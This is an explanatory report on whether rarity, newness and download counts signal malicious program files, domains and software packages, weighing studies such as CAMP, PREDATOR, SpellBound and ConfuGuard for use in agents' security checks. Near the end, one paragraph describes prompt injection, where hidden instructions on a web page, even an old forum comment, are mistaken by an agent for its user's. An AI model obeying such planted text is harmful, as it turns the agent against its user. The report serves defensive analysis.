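Some evidence suggests that common malware accounts for many encounters. In *Does Prevalence Matter?*, Stewart, Blackbird and colleagues (2015) rescored a test of 17 antivirus products, giving more weight to malware that more computers had encountered. The lowest score rose from 86.26% to 98.83%, so most of the malware the products missed was malware that few people would have encountered. However, the new scores also accounted for the reach of each file's malware family. As the researchers point out, a family that produces a new file for every victim can affect millions of people, although each file affects only one. Their results therefore can't show what share of malware encounters involve singletons.

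### Rare downloads are riskier than rare files

Many of the singletons in the Symantec data were files created on the computer where they were found. Agents more often need to judge files that come from elsewhere, and the proportions look very different for downloads.

*Exploring the Long Tail of (Malicious) Software Downloads*, by Rahbarinia, Balduzzi and Perdisci, is the Trend Micro study that found unlabelled files on 69% of machines. It covered 1.79 million program files that people downloaded from the web and then ran during seven months of 2014. The data left out downloads from major software companies, and Trend Micro's software stopped reporting a file once 20 machines had downloaded it. This makes it a study of rare downloads by design, and almost 90% of the files appeared on one machine.

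Two years later, the researchers could confirm that 9.9% of the files were malicious and 2.3% were harmless. Another 4.8% were probably malicious or probably harmless, and 83% remained unknown. Among the confirmed files, malicious ones outnumbered harmless ones by about four to one, whereas in the Symantec data harmless singletons outnumbered malicious ones by 80 to one.

Part of this difference comes from how the researchers labelled files. They counted a file as malicious if any of ten leading antivirus products detected it. They counted it as harmless if it was on a list of known good software, or if every product on VirusTotal, a service that scans files with dozens of antivirus products, still passed it after two years. Nobody had sent most of the rare files to VirusTotal or put them on a list, so they stayed unknown.

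Even so, about 10% of these rare downloads would be malicious if every unknown file were harmless, and about 95% if every unknown file were malicious. The lower figure is eight times the share among Symantec's singletons. Roughly a third of the confirmed malicious files were adware or "potentially unwanted programs", such as toolbars bundled with other software. Leaving those out lowers the minimum to about 7%.

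Rarity may not cause the whole increase, because downloads of every kind may be riskier than files in general. The study has no popular downloads to compare with, so it gives no likelihood ratio for rarity. It does show that an agent should treat an unfamiliar program from the web very differently from one that its own compiler made.

Rahbarinia and colleagues learned simple rules from the labelled files, such as "if this company signed the file, it is malicious", and applied them to the unknown ones. Three-quarters of the rules used the file's signer. The rules labelled 28% of the unknown files, about three-quarters of them as malicious. Nobody could check these labels, but they give some reason to think the true share of malware was well above the minimum.

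### How Google judged unfamiliar downloads

Google's system for checking downloads in the Chrome browser combined rarity with other evidence about a file's origin. *CAMP* (Rajab, Ballard and colleagues, 2013) describes how it worked for about 200 million users between February and July 2012. The system was called Content-Agnostic Malware Protection because it classified files without examining their contents.

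When someone downloaded a file, the system went through these steps:

1. Chrome looked for the web address on a list of known malware sites, and warned the user if it was there.
2. Chrome checked whether the file was of a type that could harm the computer, such as a program.
3. Chrome compared the site and the file's signer with lists of trusted ones. Google added a site or signer only after watching it for at least 90 days without any sign of malware.
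4. If none of this settled the matter, Chrome sent Google a description of the download. This included the file's hash, size and signature, the web address, the server's numerical address and any pages that had redirected the user there.
5. Google's server looked up the history of each of these details and returned a verdict of benign, malicious or unknown. Chrome showed a warning for the last two.

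The first three steps settled about 70% of downloads without contacting Google.

In step 5, the history consisted of pairs of counts {p, n}, which the researchers call aggregates, where p is the number of malicious downloads and n is the total. If Google had observed ten downloads from a server and six were malicious, the aggregate was {6, 10}. The system kept aggregates for several periods, from one day to about three months. A typical rule compared the malicious share, p/n, with a threshold and also required n to be large enough for that share to be meaningful. Any single rule could trigger a warning.

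The individual rules were weak. At thresholds strict enough for 95% precision, recall was below 20% using a site's history and below 15% using a server's history. The rules worked much better together because they mostly caught different files.

A separate rule produced the verdict "unknown". It applied if a download met all three of these conditions:

- Google had never analysed the file.
- The file had no signature that the user's computer trusted.
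- Neither the file nor the site it came from was popular.

In June 2012 the whole system caught about 70% of malicious downloads. Its false-positive rate was around 1% for most of the six months and rose to about 2% three times. These rates give a likelihood ratio of 35 to 70, similar to that of Li and colleagues' system, which did examine the files. The rates apply only to downloads that reached Google's server. Counting the downloads that Chrome approved by itself as harmless too would lower a 2% false-positive rate to 0.6%.

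The researchers don't report precision, but their other figures allow an estimate. The server received 8 to 10 million requests a day and flagged 200,000 to 300,000 of them, or nearly 3%. If it flagged 1–2% of the harmless requests, between a third and two-thirds of the flags were false.

The rates also describe the whole system, so they don't show how well the "unknown" rule worked by itself. Rajab and colleagues say only that its precision and recall looked similar to those of the individual site and server rules.

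### How much did "unknown" reveal?

The same paper also tests a cruder rule, which is to treat anything unfamiliar as bad. The researchers took 10,000 web addresses that CAMP had classified as malicious and 10,000 that it had classified as benign, and looked them up in other companies' website-rating services. Three of these services had no rating for many of the addresses. The researchers calculated what would happen if each service counted its unrated addresses as bad, in addition to those it already listed as bad. The table gives their percentages, with likelihood ratios worked out from them.

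| | Trend Micro | Symantec | McAfee SiteAdvisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious addresses flagged (bad or unrated) | 76% | 46% | 45% |
| Benign addresses flagged (bad or unrated) | 59% | 24% | 29.5% |
| Likelihood ratio, bad or unrated | 1.3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| Likelihood ratio, listed as bad | 3.1 | 3.2 | 1.7 |
| Likelihood ratio, unrated | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

All of these ratios are low. If one address in 100 were malicious, finding that Symantec had no rating for an address would raise the probability that it was malicious from 1% to about 1.8%. The researchers considered the false-positive rates too high for practical use. The test treated CAMP's own verdicts as correct, so it measures only how far the other services agreed with CAMP.

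When an address is missing from Trend Micro's database, it mostly means Trend Micro hasn't rated it. CAMP's "unknown" had a narrower meaning. Chrome had already excluded downloads from trusted sites and signers, and Google could see what 200 million people were downloading, so a file that still looked unfamiliar was unusual. "Unknown" was therefore plausibly stronger evidence in CAMP than in the other services.

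Rajab and colleagues go further and call it "a very strong indicator" of malware. They tracked sites that had served "unknown" files over ten days in November 2012. By the next day, 74% of the sites no longer appeared in Chrome's requests, and after ten days 80% had disappeared. The researchers suspect that these sites were malicious and that their owners had abandoned them to avoid blocklists.

This evidence is weaker than it looks because a site disappeared from the data when no Chrome user downloaded anything from it that needed checking, even if the site still existed. The rule for "unknown" selected unpopular sites, and a harmless site with one download a month would also disappear from the data the next day. Interpreting the 74% requires the disappearance rate for small harmless sites, which the researchers don't give.

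At first, Google's later analysis of the files also seemed to be evidence against the idea that rare files are more likely to be malware. Only 0.02% of the sites changed from "unknown" to malicious, while 8% changed to clean. When the researchers inspected the most popular "clean" sites by hand, they found that almost all of them hosted dangerous downloads that Google's analysis had missed. This is a good reason to distrust the 8% figure, but popular sites may not be typical of the rest.

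The best support for the "unknown" rule is a single campaign that ran from 13 February to 1 March 2012. The attackers offered a fake antivirus program that made victims' computers unusable until they paid a fee. They used more than 13,000 web domains under uni.me, which gave out free names, and the median domain was in use for 406 seconds. Each server changed its file about every ten minutes, and Google counted over 41,000 different files. When the researchers submitted one of them to VirusTotal, only one of 40 antivirus products recognised it.

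No list of bad sites or bad files could have kept up with this. CAMP returned "unknown" from the start, before Google had any samples, so users got a warning. The attackers used only five IP addresses in two weeks, so the server rules would have been effective once Google had some samples.

The campaign also shows that the result of a newness check depends on which name is checked. The 13,000 names were all subdomains of uni.me, so checking the age of the registered domain would have given the same result for all of them, however new they were. CAMP avoided this problem by treating each name under a service like uni.me as a separate site.

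### How reliable are the labels?

Every figure for recall or precision depends on how the files were labeled. Google's labels came from its own system, which ran each file on a simulated computer and monitored its behavior. Google designed the system to avoid false alarms, even if that meant missing some malware. To check the labels, the researchers took 1,100 files labeled malicious and 1,100 labeled clean, all new to VirusTotal. Ten days later, 99% of the files labeled malicious and 12% of those labeled clean were each flagged by at least a fifth of VirusTotal's antivirus products. Many of that 12% were adware, which Google designed its system to ignore.

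When Google's analysis wrongly cleared a file, a correct warning from CAMP counted as a false positive and a failure to warn counted as a success. The true false-positive rate may therefore be lower than 1–2%, and true recall may be lower than 70%. The evaluation also left out files that Google could not obtain, and the fake antivirus campaign suggests that these include some of the most elusive malware.

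The evidence also conflicts on missing signatures, one of CAMP's three conditions. Rajab and colleagues found that most requests for malware involved unsigned files, and took a trusted signature as a good sign. Two years later, Rahbarinia and colleagues found valid signatures on 66% of malicious downloads and only 30.7% of harmless ones. On those figures, a missing signature has a likelihood ratio of 34/69, or about 0.5, so it halves the odds of malware. The signed malware was mostly adware and programs that install other malware, which depend on persuading someone to run them. Only 1.2% of the programs that stole banking details were signed. A missing signature is therefore still a slight warning of the worst kinds of malware, with a ratio of about 1.4.

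Academic researchers often leave the difficult cases out of their tests. *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) describes a common practice of discarding files on which antivirus products disagree. This would have removed more than a quarter of the files in its data from real computers. Testing only on the easier files that remain tends to make any detection method look better than it is.

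### What has changed since these studies

van Liebergen, Caballero and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into VirusTotal*, give the most useful newer figures. In one month of late 2021, tens of millions of Windows computers with one company's antivirus software reported 686.5 million distinct files. The software raised alerts for 1.9 million of them, or about 0.3%. The researchers cite the 94% and 80-to-one figures from Li and colleagues' paper but did not measure them again. If 89% of files were still singletons, then at most 0.3% of singletons set off an alert, even if all the detected malware was among them. That is lower than the 1.2% from the earlier data, although the two studies may not have defined malware in the same way.

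Their work also shows how little of the world's malware any one company sees. They compared the antivirus company's records with a year of files from VirusTotal, and found that less than 2% of the malicious ones had appeared on the company's customers' computers. They also checked a sample of malware that the company had detected but that was missing from their VirusTotal data, and found that 89% of it had never been submitted to VirusTotal. A file that looks like a singleton to one company may therefore be known to another.

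Malware may have become more varied since then. Channel Insider's *WatchGuard* (2026) reports that the security company WatchGuard's count of unique malware on customers' computers rose by 1,548% in the second half of 2025, while total malware fell slightly. If malicious singletons had multiplied by the same factor of about 16 since Li and colleagues' study, and harmless ones had not increased, there would now be about five harmless singletons for each malicious one, and blocking every singleton would have a precision of about 17%. But harmless singletons have probably multiplied too, partly because people now use agents to write and compile so much software. No recent study appears to have counted both kinds.

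New files also seem to be a poor guide to which computers get infected. OpenText (2025), a software company with its own antivirus products, found that 73.8% of the new program files it saw in 2024 were on business PCs and the rest were on home PCs. Yet business PCs had a lower infection rate that year, 2.39% compared with 3.07% for home PCs, and the gap widened in 2025, when the rates were 2.67% and 4.97% (OpenText, 2026). The comparison is loose, because the share of new files also depends on how many computers of each kind OpenText monitors, and businesses may have better protection. But it fits the earlier finding that much of what is new and unique on a computer comes from ordinary work.

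## Are new domains more likely to be harmful?

Newness is a better warning sign for domains than rarity is for program files. Learning that a domain is less than 30 days old multiplies the odds that it is harmful by roughly 16. But a rule that blocked all such domains would probably miss about 60% of harmful domains, because many attackers wait more than a month before using a domain or use websites that belong to someone else.

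### How old is a domain?

A domain's registration record usually shows when the domain was registered. Anyone can request the record through WHOIS, a lookup system, or through its replacement, RDAP, which returns the information in a form programs can easily read. Interisle notes that ICANN, the organisation that oversees generic endings such as .com, requires registries and registrars to provide this data. The data is often incomplete or missing for country endings such as .de.

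When a domain has no registration date, researchers turn to three other sources:

- Zone files are a registry's lists of the domains under its ending. Archives keep daily copies, so the first copy that includes a domain usually dates it to within a day or so.
- Passive DNS is a log of the lookups that computers make when they connect to domains. It gives the date when whoever keeps the log first observed the domain.
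- Certificate logs are public lists of the certificates that websites need for encrypted connections. A site's first certificate shows roughly when its owner set it up.

Lim, Mok and colleagues (2025), in *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration*, looked for dates in all of these sources for 690,502 phishing domains, which host fake sites that trick people into giving away passwords. Registration records supplied a date for 62.4% of the domains, and the other sources raised this to 76.3%.

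The dates can also differ by months. If a criminal buys a domain in January and first uses it in June, it is five months old by its registration date but new in passive DNS. The opposite happens when a domain expires and somebody else registers it, because the registration date resets while passive DNS records may go back years. Spamhaus, which runs widely used blocklists, counts a domain as new in its *Domain Reputation Update* (2026) if it is newly registered or newly observed. A count of "newly observed" domains can therefore include old ones that have only just come into use.

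### What share of new domains is harmful?

Published estimates of the share of new domains that are harmful go as high as 25%, but the share that criminals registered for phishing is probably closer to 2.5%. Most of the gap comes from differences in how harmful domains are defined.

The highest figures come from companies that sell security or domain data. Infoblox (2025) classified 25.1% of 100.8 million newly observed domains as "malicious or suspicious", a category that combines domains that did harm with domains that only looked as if they might. CircleID's *Global Domain Activity Trends Seen in Q1 2026* (2026) reports an analysis by WhoisXML API, which found that 6.7 million of the 26.5 million domains registered in that quarter "were registered with malicious intent". Since many of these domains were only weeks old, the figure must be partly a prediction.

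Interisle's 10% figure for generic domains registered in 2025 counts only those listed on at least one of its blocklists. These cover phishing and malware, but also scams, fake shops and other sites that the lists' operators consider too risky to visit. According to WhoAPI, a domain-data company, ICANN responded that blocklisting a domain is not the same as having actionable evidence of abuse.

Interisle reached its higher estimate of 20% in two steps. It first projected that the share would rise to 12% by the end of 2026 as more of the domains were listed. It then added two unlisted domains for every three listed ones, because ICANN researchers had found about that many extra domains in the same batches of registrations. The second step assumes that the same criminal bought the extra domains for the same purpose as the malicious ones.

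A stricter count would include only phishing and malware. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Activity* (2026), which draws on the same team's work as Interisle's reports, counted 2.3 million domains that attackers had registered for phishing and that were reported between May 2025 and April 2026. Spamhaus's figures imply about 90 million new domains in the 12 months to March 2026. These figures suggest that roughly 2.5% of new domains were registered for phishing, though this is approximate because some of the phishing domains were older than the period and some of the new domains will be reported later. Malware probably adds little, because the two specialist malware lists that Interisle uses included fewer than 30,000 domains in 2025.

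Even the strict share depends on the data source. The NetBeacon Institute, which also tracks phishing and malware, uses sources that listed only 375,311 domains in 2025. Even if all of them had been new and under a generic ending, they would have made up 0.4% of that year's registrations.

| Source | What counts as bad | Share of new domains |
|---|---|---|
| Infoblox | Malicious or suspicious | 25% |
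| WhoisXML API, in CircleID | Judged to have malicious intent | 25% |
| Interisle, projection | Listed, likely to be listed, or bought in the same batch | 20% |
| Interisle, count so far | On any of its blocklists | 10% |
| Cybercrime Information Center and Spamhaus, combined | Registered by attackers and reported for phishing | About 2.5% |

Spamhaus' *Domain Reputation Updates* (2026) gives the newest totals: 57.1 million new domains and 3.37 million malicious or suspicious listings between April and September 2026. The listings include older domains, so the ratio of the two totals, 6%, is not the share of new domains that were listed.

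The share of new domains that are harmful depends almost as much on the domain's ending as on the definition used. Interisle found that attackers had registered 4.9% of 2025's new .com domains and 4.0% of new .org domains, but 34.6% under .top and 72.9% under .locker. At one registrar, 88% of new domains ended up on blocklists. A newness check would be much more informative if it also considered the ending and the registrar.

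### How soon do attackers use a new domain?

*A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) examined 1.52 million domains that VirusTotal first recorded between January and May 2026 and that at least five of its scanning engines flagged as malicious. The researchers measured the time from registration to VirusTotal's first record for the 1.16 million domains that they attributed to attackers and could date. This time was at most a day for 7.4% of the domains, at most a week for 29.9%, and more than 403 days for a tenth. The median was 60 days, although the paper's summary describes most of these domains as used "within weeks of creation".

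Phishing domains seem to be detected sooner. Lim and colleagues found a median of 16.3 days between registration and a blocklist entry for the domains they attributed to attackers. The delay varied widely with the organization that the site imitated. The median was 1.4 days for domains that imitated the US Postal Service and 440 days for those that imitated Microsoft.

All these delays overstate the time to first abuse, because somebody has to notice an attack before a domain gets on a list. Unit 42's finding that malicious content often appeared within hours of registration suggests the gap can be large. Some attackers wait on purpose, though, because they know security systems distrust young domains.

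### Harm on old domains and shared hosting

A newness check doesn't help with compromised domains, which are legitimate websites that attackers have broken into. The Cybercrime Information Center counted 3.1 million phishing domains, judged that attackers had registered 74% of them, and classed the other 26% as compromised. However, Strutt and Piscitello (2026) explain in *Phishing Landscape 2026* that they consider a domain compromised whenever they can't determine that an attacker registered it, so some of the 26% are probably attackers' domains that lacked the usual signs. The compromised share is also unstable. It fell from 36% to 20% between two consecutive quarters in the Center's figures.

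Lim and colleagues used a similar method and classed 34% of phishing domains as compromised. They looked for brand names, altered brand names, random-looking names and bulk registrations, and classed domains with none of these signs as compromised. The median age of those domains at detection was 86 days. Ordinary business and personal websites are usually much older, so many of these domains probably belonged to attackers.

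Other researchers use a domain's age to decide whether an attacker registered it or compromised it. Mashood and Nabeel classed 10.7% of their malicious domains as compromised, nearly all of them because they were at least three years old. Interisle assumes that an attacker registered any domain that is blocklisted within 90 days of registration. These methods may sort most domains correctly, but they can't be used to show that attackers' domains are newer than compromised ones, because they partly assume it.

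Shared hosting, which gives each customer a name under the service's own domain, such as example.web.app, is another problem for age checks, as the uni.me campaign showed. The Cybercrime Information Center counted 432,990 phishing attacks that used shared hosting, about 10% of the total. Interisle's *Phishing Landscape 2024* (2024) had reported a similar number, just over 450,000, but they made up 24% of the total because there was less phishing of other kinds then.

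### What would blocking every domain under 30 days achieve?

Interisle's data and Mashood and Nabeel's are enough for a rough estimate of how well such a rule would work.

Every domain passes through its first 30 days, so the rule's precision is the share of new domains that are harmful. By Interisle's count so far, that share is 10%, or about 2.5% for phishing alone. People registered about 7 million generic domains in an average 30 days of 2025. The rule would block all of them, including 6.3 million with no sign of harm.

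For recall, Mashood and Nabeel give no figure at 30 days, but it must lie between 29.9% (at a week) and 50% (at 60 days). Interpolating on a logarithmic scale gives 43.5%. This applies only to the 89.3% of malicious domains that the researchers attributed to attackers. The rest were nearly all at least three years old, so the rule would miss them:

recall ≈ 43.5% × 89.3% ≈ 39%

The false-positive rate is the number of harmless new domains, 6.3 million, divided by the number of all harmless domains. If nearly all of the roughly 252 million generic domains at the end of 2025 were harmless, the rate is about 2.5%. The likelihood ratio is then 39/2.5, or about 16. The same method works for shorter limits.

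| Block domains younger than | Recall | False-positive rate | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 7% | 0.08% | 80 |
| 7 days | 27% | 0.6% | 46 |
| 30 days | 39% | 2.5% | 16 |

Extending a seven-day limit to 30 days would catch another 12% of harmful domains but block more than four times as many harmless ones. The one-day limit has the strongest likelihood ratio but would catch very few harmful domains. Its strong ratio fits Spamhaus's observation that people rarely use a domain for legitimate purposes within 24 hours of registering it.

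The table combines two datasets that define harm differently, so the figures could easily be off by a third. True recall may be higher for attackers' own domains, since an attack starts before anyone detects it. But the data leave out attacks on shared hosting, where the rule would usually fail.

### Are rare domains riskier too?

There is much less evidence about rarity than about age. DCNN Magazine's *Infoblox unveils 2025 DNS Threat Landscape Report* (2025) reports that Infoblox saw 95% of threat-related domains in only one customer's network. As with program files, this figure can't show whether rare domains are more likely to be harmful without the equivalent figure for harmless domains.

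Mashood and Nabeel's data suggest that popular domains are not always less likely to be malicious. About 0.3% of the malicious domains in their data were among the 500,000 most popular on the web. Interisle's figures imply that there are around 400 million domains in total, so those 500,000 make up only about 0.13% of all domains. Counting each domain once, popular domains were therefore over-represented among those that VirusTotal's engines flagged. This may be because people scan popular sites more often, or because attackers gain more by hacking them. Counting visits instead of domains would probably reverse the result, since popular sites receive so much harmless traffic.

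### Scoring a domain at registration

A newness rule treats all domains registered on the same day alike. In *PREDATOR*, Hao, Kantchelian and colleagues (2016) tried to identify attackers' domains before anyone had used them. Attackers need a lot of domains, so they tend to buy them in bulk and give them similar names, and the system relies on these patterns.

PREDATOR uses 22 features, according to TheDomains' *2 Universities Develop PREDATOR To Find Malicious Domains As Early As Registration* (2016). Some describe the domain, such as whether its name contains digits or looks random. Others describe its history, including whether it existed before and how recently it expired. The rest compare it with other domains that the same registrar sold within the same five minutes. A classifier learns each feature's weight from known examples, then scores every new domain.

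On five months of .com and .net registrations from 2012, PREDATOR caught 70% of malicious domains with a false-positive rate of 0.35%, which gives a likelihood ratio of 200. All the domains were brand new when PREDATOR scored them, so a flag is evidence beyond newness itself. At the 4.9% base rate that Interisle found for new .com domains, a flag would mean a 91% probability of harm. Even so, 0.35% of the harmless .com domains registered in 2025 would be about 130,000 false alarms, so delaying and investigating a flagged domain makes more sense than refusing it. PREDATOR's accuracy may be different today because attackers have had time to adapt since 2012.

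Some registries now do something similar. Nosyk and colleagues cite work on systems that screen new registrations, including Premadoma, which helps registries stop malicious ones, and RegCheck, which assesses the risk of new .nl domains.

Newer research systems also use what happens after registration. *MANTIS* (2025) looks for domains on hosting infrastructure with a bad reputation and can flag some before their web pages are fully running. Its precision was 98.8% after sanity checks, so the figure isn't directly comparable with PREDATOR's. *DomainDynamics* (2024) builds a timeline from a domain's registration records, name-server settings and certificates, and scores the risk at each point. This could help assess an old domain that has recently changed hands, which a simple age check would pass.

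An agent could not run PREDATOR by itself, because it sees only one domain at a time. It would need a service that has data on the other domains in the batch. The agent can look up a domain's ending, registrar and registration date itself, and Interisle's figures suggest that these three together would be considerably more useful than the date alone.

### Would the figures hold for an agent?

The estimates above may not apply to the domains that agents open. The 10% precision is for domains drawn at random from new registrations, but agents open domains that they find in search results, documentation or users' messages, where most malicious new domains may never appear. No published study appears to have recorded the ages of the domains that agents open.

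If one in 1,000 of the domains an agent opens is harmful, a domain less than 30 days old has a 1.6% probability of being harmful. That is the same as for a flagged package in the invented registry, and well below 10%. The likelihood ratio could be higher than 16 for an agent if almost all the harmless domains it opens are old and well known, because far fewer than 2.5% of them would then be less than 30 days old. But an agent whose job is to research new companies would open many harmless new domains, which would lower the ratio.

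The risk also depends on how the agent comes across a domain. Many phishing links reach people by email or text message. An agent that manages someone's inbox will encounter the same links, but an agent that writes software mostly won't. Checking a domain's age should be especially useful when the agent has invented the address.

Blocklists also reflect harm to people, but a page can harm an agent by including hidden instructions that the agent mistakes for its user's (prompt injection). An attacker could put such instructions in a comment on a ten-year-old forum. These studies don't measure how often that happens or how old the domains are. A coding agent also visits many test sites and small projects on shared hosting, where the age of the registered domain doesn't indicate whether a page is harmful.

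## Do age and download counts reveal malicious packages?

A low download count is almost no evidence that a package is malicious, because more than nine in ten packages have one. It becomes useful when the package's name closely resembles that of a much more popular package. Checking a package's age helps catch newly created malicious packages, and checking the age of each version also helps catch hijacked releases. But some malware has stayed in the registries for years and would pass any age check.

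### Lookalike names and the popularity gap

Typosquatting means registering a package name close to a popular one so that people install the wrong package. Names in a large registry often resemble each other by chance, so *SpellBound* (Taylor, Vaidya and colleagues, 2020) combined a test of similarity with a test of popularity.

Before the package manager installs anything, their tool, SpellBound, warns the user if two conditions hold:

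- The package has fewer than 15,000 downloads a week.
- Its name resembles that of a package with at least 15,000.

The researchers reasoned that attackers gain little by imitating a package few people install, and assumed that a popular package is never the impostor. They treated two names as similar if they differed in one of six ways, such as a missing letter, two swapped letters, reordered words or a number added at the end.

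SpellBound's best find was loadsh, which had 2,593 downloads a week, compared with 27.7 million for lodash, the package it resembled. Taylor and colleagues emailed the maintainers of packages that depended on loadsh, and the three who replied had all meant to use lodash. The loadsh package contained no malware, but it was a copy of an old lodash version with a known security flaw.

The similarity rules matched about 60% of the typosquats that npm's security team had reported, and about 1% of all npm packages. A match therefore multiplied the odds of typosquatting by roughly 60. The multiplier may be lower for new attacks, because the researchers designed the rules by studying past attacks. SpellBound would have interrupted about one npm download in 1,000 and one PyPI download in 200.

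*Typosquatting and Combosquatting Attacks on the Python Ecosystem* (Vu Duc, Pashchenko and colleagues, 2020) proposed a way to find suspicious names on PyPI automatically, including combosquats, which add or rearrange whole words. The method relied on edit distance, which misses many combosquats. According to *typosquatting in package managers* (2025), only 18 of 40 past typosquats were within two edits of their targets. Popularity gives some indication of which names to protect, since IQT found that 11 of 40 typosquats on PyPI imitated one of the 50 most downloaded packages there.

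### Using metadata to clear harmless lookalikes

Most packages with suspicious names are harmless. Jiang, Çakar and colleagues (2025), in *ConfuGuard*, sampled 626 of the 640,482 packages whose names an earlier detector, Typomind, had flagged but in which nobody had found malware. They judged 464 of the 601 still available to be harmless and believed the other 137 were "stealthy" threats, meaning packages with deceptive names whose owners might add malware later.

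ConfuGuard, the detector they built, works in four steps:

1. It lists the popular packages in each registry. On npm, PyPI and RubyGems (the registry for Ruby), a package needs 5,000 downloads a week to qualify.
2. It compares every less popular package with those on the list. It also compares each popular package with any that have at least ten times as many downloads, so a fairly popular package can still count as an impostor.
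3. It looks for names within two edits of each other, or with similar meanings. For the second test, a model converts each name into a list of numbers (an embedding) that is close to those of related names.
4. It checks the metadata of the packages that remain, meaning the facts a registry publishes about a package apart from its code. For example, ConfuGuard looks for a different purpose, a maintainer in common with the popular package, and proper documentation.

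The metadata step cleared 399 of the 464 harmless lookalikes, but also 53 of the 443 real attacks. That left 88% of the attacks and 14% of the lookalikes under suspicion, a likelihood ratio of about 6. The filter is useful, but if the sample was typical, it would leave about 70,000 harmless packages from the original 640,482 under suspicion.

The paper reports that its false-positive rate fell from 77% to 13%, but the two percentages are calculated differently. The 77% is the share of sampled packages that were harmless, while the 13% uses a total that includes some of the suspected threats. The 14% above is closer to the usual definition of a false-positive rate.

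Jiang and colleagues then ran ConfuGuard for three months at a company that scans packages. Analysts there reviewed 1,561 flagged packages and confirmed 301 as threats, a precision of 19%. Only 63 of the 301 contained malware, while 230 were stealthy threats. Precision may have been higher, because stealthy threats are hard to confirm and analysts left some unreviewed. Another 37,266 flagged packages were still waiting for review.

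The researchers later ran both ConfuGuard and Typomind, which considers only names, on most of the packages from this trial. Each system found 151 threats, ConfuGuard out of 179 and Typomind out of 295, which implies recall of 84% and 51%. These recall figures are hard to compare because the researchers tested the systems on different numbers of threats, and because an earlier version of ConfuGuard had chosen the packages. ConfuGuard raised 532 false alarms and Typomind raised 322, which implies precision of 22% and 32%.

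None of ConfuGuard's rules uses a package's age. One rule treats an update in the last 30 days as a sign of legitimacy, so any newly published package would satisfy it. Checking age might therefore help ConfuGuard, though Jiang and colleagues didn't test this.

### What a download count measures

Mirrors and scanners can account for all of a small package's downloads. According to Taylor and colleagues, npm's creators estimated that a package can get up to 50 downloads a day without any developer installing it. Taylor and colleagues therefore took 350 downloads a week as the lowest count that could indicate real use.

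Malicious packages get this kind of traffic too. Datadog Security Labs counted at least 2,240 downloads of the packages in one npm malware campaign, but thought many came from automated scrapers. Some of the downloads came after npm had replaced the packages with empty placeholders.

Automated builds also add to download counts. Many software teams have a server that reinstalls a project's packages whenever someone changes the code. If the server does this 20 times a day without keeping local copies, one small project adds 140 downloads a week to every package it uses.

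Dependencies also raise download counts. Taylor and colleagues reported that installing webpack-dev-server, a tool for web developers, brought in 391 other packages. A package few people have heard of can therefore have millions of downloads because one popular package depends on it.

Unless somebody has inflated it, a download count in the millions usually means that many computers have run the package, but it doesn't mean that many people have chosen or examined the package.

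### How old and how popular are malicious packages when someone catches them?

*Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) analysed 174 malicious packages published on npm, PyPI and RubyGems between 2015 and 2019. The packages were available for an average of 209 days before anyone publicly reported them. The median was 67 days and the longest was 1,216.

Judging by these figures, a short age limit would have missed most of the exposure. A rule to distrust releases for their first 30 days could have covered at most 30/209, or 14%, of the total time the malicious ones were available. It would have covered a larger share of installs if they were concentrated in the first few days, as they probably are with hijacked releases. The 209-day average may also be too high. Ohm and colleagues could obtain the code of only 174 of the 469 malicious packages they identified, and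 much of it came from mirrors and archives, which are more likely to have copied long-lived packages.

Ohm and colleagues give no download figures, but newer reports do. *Cutting the Gordian Knot* (2026) found 219 malicious packages on PyPI with 39,420 downloads in three months. ITPro's *hackers are using these malicious npm packages to target developers* describes ten typosquats that stayed on npm for over four months. *CHASE* (2026) mentions a package that stole Amazon cloud passwords and stayed on PyPI for more than three and a half years. The table's last row shows the most downloaded package in the MALFEX campaign, described below.

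| Malicious packages | Time available | Total downloads | Weekly downloads per package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 219 on PyPI | Up to three months | 39,420 | About 14 |
| Ten npm typosquats | Over four months | 9,900 | About 55 |
| Password stealer on PyPI | March 2021 to November 2024 | 37,100 | About 190 |
| function-flag on npm | July 2024 to at least October 2026 | 37,419 | About 320 |

The weekly figures are averages over the whole period, so the first would be higher if some of the packages were available for only part of it. All four are below 350, so we can't tell from the totals whether the malware reached thousands of developers or almost none. News reports usually give the total, which makes long-lived malware look more popular than it was.

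Some malicious packages, however, have many downloads. CYFIRMA's *New NPM Supply Chain Campaign Identified* reports eleven malicious or highly suspicious npm packages with 2.72 million downloads in total. Five of these had fewer than 500 each, so the other six averaged about 450,000. A rule that allowed any package with many downloads might have let some of those six through.

### MALFEX

Security researchers described MALFEX, a malware campaign on npm, in October 2026. The campaign began in August 2023, according to *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026). *Eight Malicious npm Packages Downloaded 40,767 Times Deliver Overlord RAT and Stealer* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that a single attacker seems to have published 12 packages since then, eight of which researchers judged malicious. The malicious packages attacked Windows computers. Some installed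 a program that gave the attacker remote control, and others stole data from browsers, chat apps and cryptocurrency wallets.

One package, function-flag, accounted for 37,419 of the 40,767 downloads. The other seven averaged fewer than 500 lifetime downloads each. When the researchers reported the campaign, function-flag was more than two years old and its latest version was 14 months old, so neither age would have raised suspicion. Its download count was low but not unusual for npm.

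Reading the code might not have revealed the problem either. An install script in function-flag drew text art in a font called Bloody, and choosing that font triggered a hidden routine that downloaded a program and ran it. Another package, function-color, had no malicious code of its own but listed function-flag as a dependency. Both were still on npm when The Hacker News published its report.

The campaign may have continued. Later in October, The Hacker News' *MALFEX npm Package 'imgdecode' Hides Shellcode Loader in Windows Native Addon* (2026) linked another package to it.

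### Most harmless packages have few downloads too

In February 2020, 93.9% of npm packages and 93.3% of PyPI packages had fewer than 350 downloads a week, according to Taylor and colleagues. If a rule flagged all of these packages and caught every malicious one, its likelihood ratio on npm would still be only 100/93.9, or about 1.07. Rarity is therefore nearly useless for identifying malicious packages in a registry, as it was for program files.

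The result changes if we count installs. npm served 17.9 billion downloads a week at the time. The 1.15 million packages with fewer than 350 weekly downloads can't have accounted for more than about 400 million, or 2.2%. Their real share was probably far smaller, because most packages had no more than ten downloads a week. So if half of all malicious installs involved these packages, a low count would multiply the odds that an install is malicious by at least 22.

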